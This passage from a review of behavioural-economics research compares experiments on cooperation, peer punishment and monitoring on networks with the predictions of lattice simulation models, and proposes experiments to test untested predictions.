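| | New partners every round | Ring | Ring with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cooperation | 4% | 38% | 37% |
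| Median payoff per round | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.58 |

Fixed neighbours made a large difference. Cooperators met one another more often than chance would predict, and cooperation rose slowly during the game. With four neighbours instead of two, median cooperation was only 9%.

This agrees roughly with the rule b/c > k for networks without incentives. A player who cooperated rather than defected gave up 2 points and gave the neighbour 4, so b/c was 2. This equals the threshold with two neighbours and is far below it with four.

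Punishment did not increase cooperation on either network. On the ring with two neighbours, it eliminated the gain in payoffs, made cooperators less likely to meet one another and turned the slow rise in cooperation into a decline. Li and colleagues suggest that people interpret a fine as an attempt to hurt them rather than as a request to cooperate.

They present the experiment as a test of lattice models, including those of Helbing and colleagues. In those models, an enforcer contributes and fines defectors in the same round, but these volunteers had to choose between cooperating, defecting and punishing. A player facing a defector lost 2 points whether she cooperated or punished. Contributors therefore gained nothing directly in that round from leaving punishment to others, so the experiment could not test second-order free-riding.

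Most of the punishment replaced defection. A player who punished instead of defecting gave up 2 points to take 3 more from the neighbour, a much weaker punishment than the stated ratio of 1 to 4. The experiment is good evidence that being able to punish does not always help people on a network, but it does not show that punishers who also contribute would fail.

In *Monitoring and punishment networks in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2018) varied who could observe and punish whom in a game where players take from a shared resource instead of contributing to a pot. Groups in which everyone could monitor and punish everyone else were the least efficient, because they punished more. In every network, players fined those who took a lot, but antisocial punishment was more common in well-connected networks and in those where links worked in both directions.

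Lattice models do not capture this effect of two-way links, because punishers can always punish the defectors next to them and ordinary defectors never retaliate. If the results of Shreedhar and colleagues carry over to public goods games, limiting who can punish whom could reduce the cost of enforcement even where it does not help enforcers form clusters.

Li and colleagues cite an experimental finding that networks with hubs, or highly connected players, do little to promote cooperation.

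Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, analysed a set of laboratory experiments as a network and found that cooperation spread from person to person in every version of the game. It spread further and lasted for more rounds when punishment cost the punisher little and took a lot from the person punished. The lattice models also show that the ratio of fine to cost matters, but Bond's study concerns the spread of cooperation, not the survival of players who refuse to punish.

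### Monitoring and sanctions outside the laboratory

Peer punishment may be less common in everyday life than experiments suggest. Ozono and colleagues cite an anthropological survey that found that people in small-scale societies very rarely punish free-riders individually.

People do give up their own resources for other kinds of enforcement. *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* (Battu, 2021) summarises laboratory and field research in which those most willing to contribute also punish free-riders or take part in costly monitoring of their group. The field research includes work by Rustagi and colleagues (2010) with groups of forest users in Ethiopia.

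Monitoring resembles pool punishment in that a person who patrols a forest gives up time whether or not she catches anyone. Someone who obeys the rules but never patrols is thus a second-order free-rider even when nobody breaks them. The finding that the most willing contributors also monitor suggests that people who obey but never patrol are less common than the lattice models assume. It does not show whether they do better than their neighbours who patrol, a comparison needed to model imitation.

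Real groups can also agree on sanctions in advance. The review *Punishment* reports that punishment promotes cooperation better when group members decide on it by consensus, and that standard experiments have often left out such institutions. It adds that many experiments do not report how many people punished the same offender, so it is hard to tell whether an effect came from the size of the fine or from the number of people who disapproved. The lattice models treat these two as the same thing.

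### Do people imitate success, and do they have a type?

The estimate that imitation explains about 62% of people's choices partly supports the simulations, but several experiments fit their copying rule poorly.

On the ring with punishment, people who cooperated more earned more on average, yet cooperation declined. If people simply copied higher earners, cooperation should have risen. This isn't conclusive evidence against copying, because the comparison covers all the players, and defectors may still have earned more than the cooperators next to them. But it does show that the more profitable behaviour doesn't necessarily spread.

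Alsobay and colleagues provide indirect evidence for imitation. In longer games with chat, punishment was less effective when players could see others' earnings than when they could not. They suggest that players may lose the motivation to punish when they see non-punishers earning more, which is how second-order free-riding spreads in the simulations, or that the same information may help players identify and retaliate against punishers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

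People also follow what others do, regardless of what it earns. In *Crowdsourcing punishment*, participants became more willing to punish an unfair offer as the share of other people who wanted to punish it rose. The effect was weaker but persisted when the others belonged to past groups and could not affect the outcome. This resembles the behaviour of Szolnoki and Perc's conditional punishers. Following others in this way could also help punishers resist second-order free-riders, because someone surrounded by punishers would want to punish even if contributors who didn't punish earned more.

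Advice can spread punishment too. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) studied successive groups of ten students. In one experiment, each group left written advice for the next, and in another, some members returned to join the following group. Punishment was more effective when more members took part, and successive groups became better at coordinating it. Players could therefore learn how to punish from people who explained it to them, without comparing payoffs.

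The assumption of fixed types has less support. According to Battu, most people in experiments and field studies contribute only if others do, and they differ in how much cooperation they require first. Battu also argues that the people most willing to contribute are the most willing to punish, so contributors and punishers are not separate groups. That link may be partly an artefact, because many experiments infer willingness to cooperate from games in which players fear punishment.

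The same people also change their behaviour when circumstances change. In the police experiment, many contributors began paying for enforcement after the second-order fine was introduced. In the reward and punishment experiment, some groups punished heavily in the first few rounds, then stopped until free-riding reappeared. This behaviour is much closer to that of Perc and Szolnoki's adaptive punishers than to that of a player who punishes at every opportunity. A single round therefore doesn't show whether a contributor who isn't punishing is temporarily free-riding, is waiting for others to act, or has no reason to punish.

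### Lattice predictions that still need a test

No experiment appears to have tested the central result of the punishment simulations, the indirect territorial battle in which punishers displace unconditional cooperators. A test would need separate clusters of both strategies, with defectors between them, and a way to track which clusters grow.

Experiments with people have also not tested the cycles that keep unconditional cooperators and defectors alive under rewards or pool punishment, the abrupt changes in which strategies survive at particular fines, or the thin layers of cooperators that form between enforcers and defectors. Ozono and colleagues list the relationship between pool punishment and spatial structure as a subject for future research. The reward experiments described here used groups whose members could all interact with one another.

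Size is a serious obstacle to testing these models with people. The sessions in Li and colleagues' main experiment had fewer than 40 people on average and lasted 50 rounds. In simulations, one of the pool-punishment cycles appeared from a random start only on lattices with more than two million players.

Smaller experiments could still test the steps these patterns depend on. Researchers could fill most of a lattice with programmed players and place volunteers along the border between punishers and defectors. When fines are costly to impose and r = 2.0, the model predicts that volunteers will keep contributing but stop punishing, since this earns them more as long as the punishers behind them remain. If they keep punishing, or stop contributing as well, the protective layer of unconditional cooperators will not form.
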